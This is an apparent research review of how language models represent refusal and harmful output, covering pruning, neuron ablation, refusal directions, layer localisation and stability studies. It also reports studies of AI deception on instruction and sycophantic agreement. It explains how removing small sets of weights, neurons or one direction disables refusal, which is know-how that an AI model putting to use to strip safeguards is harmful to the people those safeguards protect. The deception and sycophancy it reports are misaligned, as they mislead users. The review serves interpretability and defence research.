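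Ordinary performance declined modestly. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Average scores on a group of reasoning tests fell by four or five points, and instruction following declined the most.

The damage was modest on standard benchmarks, but they missed some of it. When Orgad and colleagues asked for harmless financial advice, the pruned Llama refused 70.1% of the time, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the smaller one began with an apology in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. Harmful and harmless financial questions are similar, so it is not surprising that the weights behind them overlap.

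### One mechanism or a shared part

Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They pruned weights selected using one category of request and tested the model on another, excluding prompts that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning weights selected with malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pairing gave a similar result.

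They also compared the sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was substantial between malware and physical harm, and nearly zero between a harmful category and TriviaQA. The method makes some separation from harmless tasks likely, because it excludes the weights that matter most for harmless text. But the harmful categories still overlapped after the same exclusion, so the contrast is informative.

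The paper's current title makes a weaker claim on this point than its earlier ones. The version submitted to ICLR was called *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, and the ICML version was called *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title describes a distinct mechanism "shared across harm types". This wording fits the evidence better, because transfer between categories shows that they share important weights, but each category could also have weights of its own.

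### Whether these weights are special

As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed 40,000 random weights, taking as many from each weight matrix as in the original experiment. Neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance changed, so the original effect depended on which weights they removed.

In another control, they kept the top-ranked weights and removed a similar number ranked just below them. This also made the models less harmful, but not by as much as removing the top-ranked weights, and the gap was wider for stronger attacks and larger models. The top-ranked weights are probably the most influential members of a larger group, and their number is a poor estimate of how many weights help write a harmful answer.

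The method's success with harm would mean little if it could remove any ability cleanly, but it failed to do so with factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues used it to target the weights for factual knowledge, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Factual knowledge is a very broad ability, though, and a narrower one would make a closer comparison. If the method could remove recipe-writing as cleanly as harmful answers, harmful answers would look like one of many specialised kinds of text. Orgad and colleagues accept that other separable abilities may exist.

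They say their result establishes "necessity but not sufficiency". A model that keeps only the selected weights collapses, so these weights cannot produce a harmful answer by themselves. Even "necessary" needs qualifying, because harmful answers became rarer and less useful but did not disappear. Further training on a few harmful examples also restored much of the ability.

### Writing harmful answers and refusing to

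Neurologists call it a double dissociation when one injury damages ability A but spares B, and another damages B but spares A. Both cases together are better evidence for separate mechanisms than either alone, because they rule out one ability just being more fragile.

Orgad and colleagues report that harmful answers and refusal depend on almost entirely separate sets of weights. Removing the weights for harmful answers lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, while its refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Removing the weights for refusal left a model that seldom refused and readily wrote harmful answers.

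The number of weights identified again depended on the search method. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of selecting refusal weights, one of which selected about 2,600 times as many as the other. Removing either set changed behaviour in broadly similar ways, although removing the larger set did somewhat more general damage. Any estimate of the percentage of weights that refusal depends on therefore partly reflects the method used to find them.

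Removing the harmful-answer weights damaged the models' understanding of harm more than their refusal. The pruned Llama still labelled essentially all harmful requests as harmful, but it also mislabelled 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. Its explanations of why a request was harmful fell in quality from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. These scores come from answers whose opening words the researchers supplied. Without those words, both pruned models refused to explain nearly every time.

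Orgad and colleagues could not isolate the ability to recognise harm in Llama. As they removed more of the weights for it, the model's general knowledge and coherence declined too. In Qwen2.5-14B, they could remove the ability while leaving most others intact, so models differ in how separable it is.

### Neurons that switch refusal on or off

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, looked for whole neurons that control refusal. They identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how often eight models refused harmful requests with and without these neurons. Removing them reduced refusals by 98% in Qwen2.5-7B, by 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 36% in Qwen2.5-3B. The abstract describes a reduction of over 50%, but the reduction was smaller in two of the eight models.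 Average accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed within a point of its original level.

Herring and colleagues conclude that refusal is a sparse gate on an otherwise capable model. Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence. They did not test random sets of neurons of the same size, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. Fewer refusals also did not always mean more harmful content. A separate measure of the answers' harmfulness rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models.

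An intervention on 0.1% of neurons is larger than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 459 neurons with around 5.6 million weights attached, or 140 times the 40,000 weights in the example from Orgad and colleagues.

Studies of MLP neurons can also miss a large part of refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how much each block contributes to the direction of activity associated with refusal in four models. Attention made the largest individual contributions, while the MLP blocks' contributions were smaller and more evenly spread.

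Removing weights can also make a model refuse more. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set selected rows of the weight matrices to zero, each of which silences one output of an attention or MLP block. This made models refuse requests involving hate or crime, with few extra refusals of harmless requests and no loss of fluency. Zeroing the same number of random rows in the same layers had little effect. Eswar and colleagues claim only that the selected rows are sufficient to install refusal, not that they are necessary, because different search methods succeeded with largely different rows.

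Their comparison of search methods is useful for judging other studies. They removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important in Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It was 98 when a gradient method had chosen the rows and about 140,000 when average activity had. The activity ranking was almost perfectly reproducible, so a method can be consistent and still be wrong about what matters. (Herring and colleagues use differences in activity, which may be a better guide than averages.)

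Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, developed a defence that activates refusal neurons instead of removing them. They test each neuron for higher average activity on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and correct for the huge number of tests so that no more than about 5% of the accepted neurons should be false discoveries. They also check how each neuron responds to ordinary tasks, using

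ρ = (μ_task − μ_benign) / (μ_harmful − μ_benign)

where each μ is the neuron's average activity on one kind of prompt. A neuron with averages of 1.0 on harmful prompts, 0.2 on benign ones and 0.3 on ordinary tasks has a ρ of 0.125. If its average on ordinary tasks were 0.7, ρ would be 0.625, and the method would reject it for exceeding the limit of 0.5.

The defence holds the chosen neurons at their average level for harmful prompts. These neurons made up 0.23% of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14% in Qwen2.5-32B. The defence reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks to 2% or less in all four models tested, and lowered scores on a conversation benchmark by 0.5% to 5.3%. Applying it to every prompt gave similar results to applying it only to prompts that a detector marked as suspicious, so its success does not depend on the detector.

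Zhao, Li and colleagues call these neurons "statistically certified", but their test shows only a difference in activity, and a neuron can respond to harm without contributing to refusal. The test is also easy to pass, because they note that almost every neuron behaves differently on the two kinds of prompt. They therefore rank the neurons and take a fixed number from the top, so the 0.23% reflects how many they chose to keep. The evidence that the neurons influence refusal comes from the jailbreak results.

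Safety looks much less sparse in reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. In the models trained for harmlessness, silencing the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data reduced accuracy on safety tasks by an average of 12 points. Nearly half of these neurons were also among the top 10% for helpfulness, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. The two goals therefore seem to rely on many of the same neurons.

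### Why a small gate can control a lot of knowledge

Refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice, which a network can represent with very few weights however much dangerous knowledge it stores. Suppose a model has knowledge of 1,000 dangerous subjects and uses 100,000 weights for each, or 100 million in total. A single neuron that becomes active whenever a request is harmful could make the model refuse in all 1,000 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, that neuron would have about 12,000 weights. Disabling it would end all the refusals without changing the 100 million weights that store the knowledge.

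Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of refusal in real models contained several dozen influential features, rather than one. But the example still shows why we can't infer from the number of neurons that control refusal how widely a model stores harmful knowledge.

It also explains an asymmetry that Zhao, Li and colleagues use to argue against defences such as TraceRouter. Supplying the signal that normally triggers refusal is enough to make a model refuse, but a defence that tries to stop harmful content from getting through has to block every route the content could take. They assume that harmful meaning is widely distributed and do not test this directly, though the harmful answers that remained after pruning in Orgad and colleagues' hardest test are consistent with it.

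Harmful answers depend on few weights, and removing those weights leaves much of the model's knowledge intact. But they are spread over many more layers than refusal is, so there is probably no single point that all harmful answers have to pass through.

### Hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a simple classifier to predict from MLP activity whether an answer was a hallucination, meaning something false presented as fact. A penalty pushed the classifier to use few neurons, and it kept between 0.001% and 0.035% of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept about nine, which predicted hallucinations on TriviaQA with 70% accuracy, compared with 56% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, however, the selected neurons were less accurate than the random ones (43% against 51%).

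When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions, though in some models compliance dropped at intermediate settings. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. If that is right, hallucination and harmful compliance share a cause.

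Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two four-billion-parameter models. They replicated the prediction result but found only a tiny causal effect. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma 3 lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the chosen neurons.

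The direction of the change is also puzzling, because suppressing neurons that promote hallucination should make a model more accurate. Cavus and colleagues count any refusal to answer as wrong, so a more cautious model could lose accuracy without stating more falsehoods. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 were highly correlated with neurons the classifier left out. This is a known effect of the penalty: if ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier keeps one or two and drops the rest, because the others add little. So nine neurons may be enough to predict a hallucination even if hundreds are involved in producing it.

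### Deception and sycophancy

Researchers studying deception have mostly counted attention heads. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested a model on questions where it lied more than 90% of the time when told to, and made mistakes less than 10% of the time when not. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. But lying on instruction is a fairly simple behaviour. The 12 heads might carry the instruction to lie, and a model that deceived without being told to might not need them.

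*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses more demanding controls. In a bluffing game, it finds the smallest set of heads for which substituting honest activity at least halves the probability of a deceptive sentence, then tests that set unchanged in four other settings. The controls include random heads, random heads from the same layers, and activity copied from other deceptive sentences. Copying deceptive activity tests whether the replacement has to be honest or whether any replacement would reduce deception. Eliminating deception, rather than halving it, would presumably take a larger set of heads.

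Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. Any attention head that helps choose an answer will look important in this test, even if it has nothing to do with the user's opinion. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options and stated no opinion, so that the model had a legitimate reason to give a different letter. Heads that mattered only when there was an opinion were probably carrying information about it.

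Chen and colleagues found that silencing a few of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions that included no opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Sycophancy prompted by a bare "Are you sure?" also depended on different heads.

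Findings on sycophancy are also mixed. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that only a small subset of attention heads in a Gemma-3 model encodes sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), 26 of the 96 heads tested were selective for one of three kinds of sycophancy, and none were selective for the other two. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) detected sycophancy with about 80% accuracy from a handful of SAE features, compared with 60% from the raw activity. However, fine-tuning guided by the SAE-based detector worked better than fine-tuning guided by the raw-activity detector in Gemma-2-2B, but worse in Gemma-2-9B.

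*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as a "distributed weakening of independent judgment", based on changes in activity and connections across the network. This is compatible with the findings about heads, because a few early heads could pass on the user's opinion and so change activity in much of the model. A study that measures activity would then find a widespread change, while a study that removes parts of the model would find that a few are important.

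Even when sycophancy depends on few weights, those weights may not be specific to it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user. The models became much less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights important for the two behaviours overlapped considerably.

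The same link appears in unpruned models. Across a mixture of questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer a user suggested 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignores good evidence more often. Shapira and colleagues noticed the side effect of pruning because they tested for it. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and from those scores alone the pruned weights would have seemed specific to sycophancy.

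## Which layers carry the recognition of harm, the refusal and the harmful answer

Researchers have placed the layers behind harmful behaviour and refusal anywhere from the second layer to the last quarter of the network. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things: where information about harm is available, where an intervention changes whether the model refuses, or where the model forms the words of its answer.

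### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activity at one layer. It calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the activity, and training sets w and b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The usual measure of its accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

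A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream carries the words of the prompt forward from the first layer, so a probe can succeed by detecting vocabulary that does not affect the model's decision.

In Llama-3.2-3B, layer 7 separated harmful from harmless prompts better than layer 10. But *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that layer 10 was the best place to intervene on refusal, while at layer 7 no strength of intervention passed both of the paper's causal tests. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, found that a probe could detect harmful intent at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. Changing whether a single layer ran still turned six refusals into harmful answers, though 170 others did not change. Whether a model refuses is therefore not always fixed by the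 time harm is detectable, though changing one layer seldom alters the outcome.

### Where information about harm appears

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on what each attention block and each MLP block adds to the residual stream. They tested 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, along with the assistant trained from each. In all 36 models, the probes detected harm better on average from the attention blocks' output than from the MLP blocks' output, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, whereas adding the MLP output did not. This makes sense because the harmfulness of a request often depends on a combination of words, and only attention brings together information from different words.

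Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the signal through every layer of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer they found the direction v that best separated harmful from safe prompts, and compared it with h, the activity at the prompt's last token:

projection = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the projections of harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers. Those of harmless prompts showed no such rise. The signal crossed a fixed threshold at around layer 7 for jailbreaks but only at around layer 19 for social stereotypes.

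Each layer has its own harm direction, so the measurement does not follow a single signal as it grows through the layers. Depth made little difference to how well Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier detected harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 80.4 using the first third of the layers, 84.9 using the last third and 86.3 using all of them. With random directions in place of the harm directions, it still scored 77.2.

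Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, seem to contradict the finding that harm is readable in early layers. They trained or obtained SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and looked for informative features in eight languages. Early layers had almost no such features, and the strongest ones were nearly always in the last third of the network.

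The explanation is that Upadhyaya and Sikdar labelled each prompt by whether the model's own answer was harmful, and the features had to predict that label. Their main dataset consists of potentially harmful questions, so the model has to recognise harm in most of the prompts, and that recognition would not help much to predict which answers are harmful. The late features are therefore better evidence of what the model is about to do than of whether it recognises harm. But the order varied by model, with features that predicted harmful answers usually peaking before those that predicted harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, and after them in Gemma.

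### One refusal direction or several

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the activity along that direction largely stopped models from refusing 100 harmful instructions, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

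The term "single direction" refers to the number of dimensions involved in refusal, not their location in the network. A direction can involve every coordinate of a layer's activity, and Arditi and colleagues removed this one at every layer and every token. Refusal could therefore depend on one direction without being sparse or concentrated in a few layers.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted eleven, each from a different category of refusal. They fell into two loose groups, one for safety and content policy and one for tasks that make no sense as stated. Removing a single safety direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models almost eliminated refusals on standard safety prompts, but in categories unrelated to safety, about 30% to 50% of refusals remained. The directions still overlap a good deal. One of the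 safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.89 with the other ten, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Directions can also act at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two directions in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The direction that produced evasive replies had an effect from layer 9 onwards, while the one that produced the language of content safety had an effect only from layer 20. Removing the second direction at layer 31 changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". By that depth, the direction seems to control the form of a refusal as well as whether one occurs.

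It is harder to show from geometry alone that harm and refusal have separate directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. But two directions for the same thing can differ widely. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) extracted one harm direction from the last token and another from the largest values across all tokens. They were about 73 degrees apart (cosine 0.3), yet each still detected harm well with the other's extraction method (AUROC 0.91 to 0.99).

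A low cosine similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things. The experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues described earlier is better evidence, because pushing activity along the two directions had different effects on the model's answers about a request.

### Deciding to refuse and writing the refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. They calculated a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a separate refusal direction by comparing the model's activity when it refused with its activity when it complied. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 at any layer. The size of the change that accompanied refusal grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. (Activity in the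 residual stream tends to grow with depth anyway, and layer 18 is an outlier in this model, so these sizes exaggerate the difference.)

They then added the harm direction while the model was answering harmful requests it would normally comply with. The percentage of these answers that became refusals depended on the layer:

| Layer where they added the harm direction | Answers that became refusals |
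|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

Strengthening the harm signal after about layer 12 is too late to make much difference. In a fuller test at layer 10, strengthening it gave a refusal rate of 65%, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size, and caused refusals on only 4% of harmless prompts.

The harm direction worked only when Kompella and Mahajan added it at every generated token. Adding it once at layer 10 made refusal words more likely in the prediction read from that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. The model apparently reaches its refusal over many tokens, so a measurement at one token could miss part of the process. Sarvam-30B reasons in writing before it answers, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether the result holds for other models.

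Weng and colleagues measured the writing of refusals more directly. They took the residual stream partway through the network, applied the model's final output step as if no layers remained, and compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(refusal-word scores) − log Σ exp(compliance-word scores)

A block's contribution is the evidence after the block minus the evidence before it. If an MLP block raises the evidence by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, it adds 2.5 units of refusal specifically in response to harm. By this measure, MLP blocks added more than attention blocks in all 18 assistant models, and the last quarter of the network accounted for a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive contributions.

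The method favours late layers to some extent, because it counts only blocks that directly promote refusal words, not middle blocks that act by activating late ones. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the last quarter of layers supplied only 23% in the base models, about what an even spread would give.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the early and late stages are connected. They altered early attention blocks, which changed the final refusal evidence, then reset the later MLP blocks to their original output. This removed much of the change, and considerably more than resetting later attention blocks did, so at least part of the influence of early attention reaches the output through late MLP blocks. This is good evidence for a pathway, but the pathway leads to refusal and connects whole classes of blocks.

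In six reasoning models, harm was detectable throughout the written reasoning, but the MLP blocks added little refusal signal until the first word of the visible answer. Researchers who measured activity only during the reasoning would find that these models recognise harm but have hardly begun to refuse.

### Removing, scaling and transplanting layers

In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) located refusal in much earlier layers. They removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and recorded which removals turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Layer 2 belonged to such a run for about 76% of prompts, and layers beyond 13 almost never did. But removing an early layer changes the input to every later one, so we would also expect this result if early layers detect harm and later ones produce the refusal. The method also credits each layer in a run with the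 effects of its neighbours.

They then restricted two other interventions to groups of seven layers. One silenced neurons whose activity predicted refusal. The other shifted all of a layer's activity towards its average on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered, having originally refused them all:

| Layers altered | Neurons silenced | Activity shifted |
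|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| Early (2–8) | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| Middle (12–18) | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| Late (22–28) | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Silencing neurons in any one group achieved less than a quarter of the full effect, and the three effects add up to only 19.2%. Eleven layers belong to no group and may account for some of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall would suggest that neurons in different groups can substitute for one another. These figures fit a behaviour that is sparse and spread over many layers, although Zhao, Li and Sun describe safety mechanisms as "highly localized".

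The right-hand column is weaker evidence about location, because the shift was half the size of the activity, and a shift that large can probably override the model's decision at almost any depth.

In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scaled one layer's blocks slightly up or down and counted safe responses to harmful questions in 18 languages. They measured the layer's sensitivity as the difference between the scaled-up and scaled-down counts. Layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B stood out in many languages, but Japanese and Korean also had peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. In all four models tested, the second and third most sensitive layers were not much less sensitive than the first. Most studies use only English prompts, so they may make refusal look more concentrated in a few layers than it is.

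In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied weights from a safety-trained model into a version without that training to see whether this would restore refusal. They tested the result on up to 30 prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. When they added MLP blocks four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful starting point in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. However, when they copied whole runs of five layers from the start, middle and end of the network, none of the three runs restored more than 11 of 30 refusals. Copying every MLP block restored up to 27. Adding more blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so the blocks' effects are not additive.

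Orgad and colleagues found that disabling refusal takes far fewer layers. They took a set of weights whose removal disables refusal and looked for the shortest run of layers in which removing those weights had the same effect. Five to seven layers were enough in each of three models. This is compatible with the transplant results, because if refusal needs many layers to work together, disrupting a few of them can be enough to stop it. The search does not rule out other short runs of layers where removing weights would also disable refusal.

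Several of these studies used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so their results for refusal can be compared without worrying much about differences between models:

| Measurement in Llama-3.1-8B | Layers (of 0–31) |
|---|---|
| Scaling the layer changes safe responses in many languages (Li, Song and colleagues) | 8 |
| Transplanted MLP blocks restore the most refusals (*Localizing Safety Alignment*) | 8–11 |
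| Harm and refusal directions are most alike (*HARC*) | About 12 |
| Removing refusal weights disables refusal (Orgad and colleagues) | 11–15 |
| Features best predict a harmful answer to an English prompt (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | 19 |
| Features best predict a harmless answer to an English prompt (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | 23 |

The three interventions give fairly similar results, with the most influential layers between 8 and 15. The later layers were identified by reading the model's activity rather than changing it. An outcome is easier to read once it has been determined, so the best layer for predicting a refusal should come after the layers that produce it.

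### Where the harmful answer comes from

The evidence on harmful answers themselves is thinner. Ganguli and Moraffah, in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differed by a few words, such as requests for tutorials on making a bomb and making a book. They then ran the harmful prompt with one component's activity copied from the harmless run. The component's indirect effect is

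IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_altered − P_harmless|

where each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The harmful prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmless prompt 0.1 and 0.9, and the altered run 0.6 and 0.4. The distance falls from 1.6 to 1.0, so the indirect effect is 0.6.

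In six small Qwen and Llama models, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Late MLP blocks had effects of about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while most attention blocks had almost none. When Ganguli and Moraffah split the MLP blocks' output into small groups of neighbouring values, most models had no statistically significant peak at any layer.

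The missing peak does not imply that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful content, although the researchers interpret it that way. If a few neurons had most of the control, the groups containing them should have had large effects. But the published graph averages the groups within each layer, which could hide a few strong ones, so it isn't good evidence for a diffuse mechanism either.

A more basic problem with using these results to locate harmful answers is that the indirect effect reflects any difference between the two prompts, including their topics. Assistant models also tend to refuse the harmful prompt and help with the harmless one, so a positive effect could mark a layer that produces refusals. In the bomb and book example, the model's most likely next token was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" after it at layers 22 and 24, and neither word begins a refusal or a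 tutorial. The negative effect in the last layer is also odd, because copying the whole residual stream from the harmless run there should reproduce the harmless output exactly and give the largest possible positive effect. The intervention must have copied something else, or the tokens of the paired prompts did not line up.

Orgad and colleagues' search is a more direct test, because it measured whether the models could still write harmful answers when they could no longer refuse. A run of layers passed if removing the selected weights within it came within 0.05 of the harmfulness score from removing them everywhere:

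| Model | Shortest run found for refusal | Depth of that run | Shortest run found for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 layers | 34–50% | 16 layers (6–56%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 of 48 layers | 50–62% | None up to half the network |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 64 layers | 62–73% | None up to half the network |

In Llama, removing the weights in the second half of the network left harmfulness at 0.67, the same as in the unmodified model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful content originates in late layers, at least for this model. Removing the weights in any of the tested blocks of eight consecutive layers also had little effect, lowering the score to 0.61 at best. The table also shows that the refusal bottleneck lies deeper in the Qwen models, so "the middle layers" only roughly describes where it will be in another model.

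The comparison between refusal and harmful answers is not quite even, because Orgad and colleagues used the much larger of their two sets of weights for refusal. Even a short run of layers therefore contained many of those weights, whereas the whole set for harmful answers was tiny. Repeating the refusal search with the smaller set would show how much of the contrast depends on the difference in size.

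The results for Qwen2.5-14B are still hard to explain by a single bottleneck. Removing the weights from all layers reduced harmfulness to 0.13. Removing only those in the first half left it at 0.70, and removing only those in the second half left it at 0.63. But removing those in layers 15 to 38, which straddle the midpoint, reduced it to 0.36. Removing some of the weights from both halves was therefore more effective than removing all of them from either half, so the weights on either side of the midpoint can probably compensate for each other.

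## Whether the same parts are found twice, and whether others take over when they are removed

If a small, fixed set of weights makes a model refuse, searches that start from different harmful prompts should find roughly the same set. If no other weights can take over, removing that set should permanently stop the refusals. Both predictions are only partly right.

### Repeating the search with other prompts

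Li and colleagues compared safety regions using ten sets of harmful prompts for each search method, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from another collection.

The methods select components of different sizes. SNIP and Wanda, both from the same study of safety regions, score single weights. SNIP scores a weight by how much the model's loss on a refusal would change without it, and Wanda by its effect on the output. Orgad and colleagues' search for harmful-answer weights uses a signed version of the SNIP score. SafeNeuron selects whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. NLSR works on the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning, adds to the original ones.

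The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (number of components in all ten regions) / (number of components in at least one region)

Suppose three searches find the weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Two weights are in all three sets and five are in at least one, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. Any two of the sets have an IoU of 0.6. Adding another search cannot raise the IoU, so a ten-way IoU is a much stricter test than comparing pairs.

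Li and colleagues also repeated the calculation after removing the components that each method ranked as important for harmless instructions:

| Method | What it selects | IoU of the ten regions | IoU without components important for harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
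| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Runs of layers | No region identified | No region identified |

The ranges cover three or four models per method. NLSR's 0.01 comes from Mistral-7B, while the values for its other two models were 0.39 and 0.45. LoRA weights may also be a poor test of stability. LoRA represents each change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change a model in the same way but have their largest LoRA weights in different positions.

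The first of SafeLayer's two stages replicated. This stage compares a layer's activity on pairs of harmless prompts with its activity on pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. With all ten sets of prompts, the two kinds of pair looked alike in early layers, diverged in the middle layers and remained different in later ones.

The second stage scales the weights in a run of layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The code for judging refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4, and they could not reproduce the original counts. When they tried two other sets of questions on Llama 2, the refusal counts had several peaks, with the scaled run ending at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. The layers in which a model starts to distinguish harmful prompts therefore seem stable, but the layers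 with the most influence on refusal depend on the questions.

### How much the regions really share

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism, but I think the figures allow a more moderate conclusion.

For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, SNIP's result is an IoU of 0.29. Ten random sets of that size would almost certainly have no weight in common, so the regions found clearly overlap, and they may share most of their weights. If ten regions of 100 weights each had 80 weights in common, and the other 20 in each region appeared in no other, the IoU would be 80 / (80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29. If every weight not common to all ten were instead missing from just one region, the same IoU would mean that the common weights made up about 31% of each region. An IoU of 0.29 is therefore compatible with regions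 that have anywhere from about 31% to about 80% of their weights in common.

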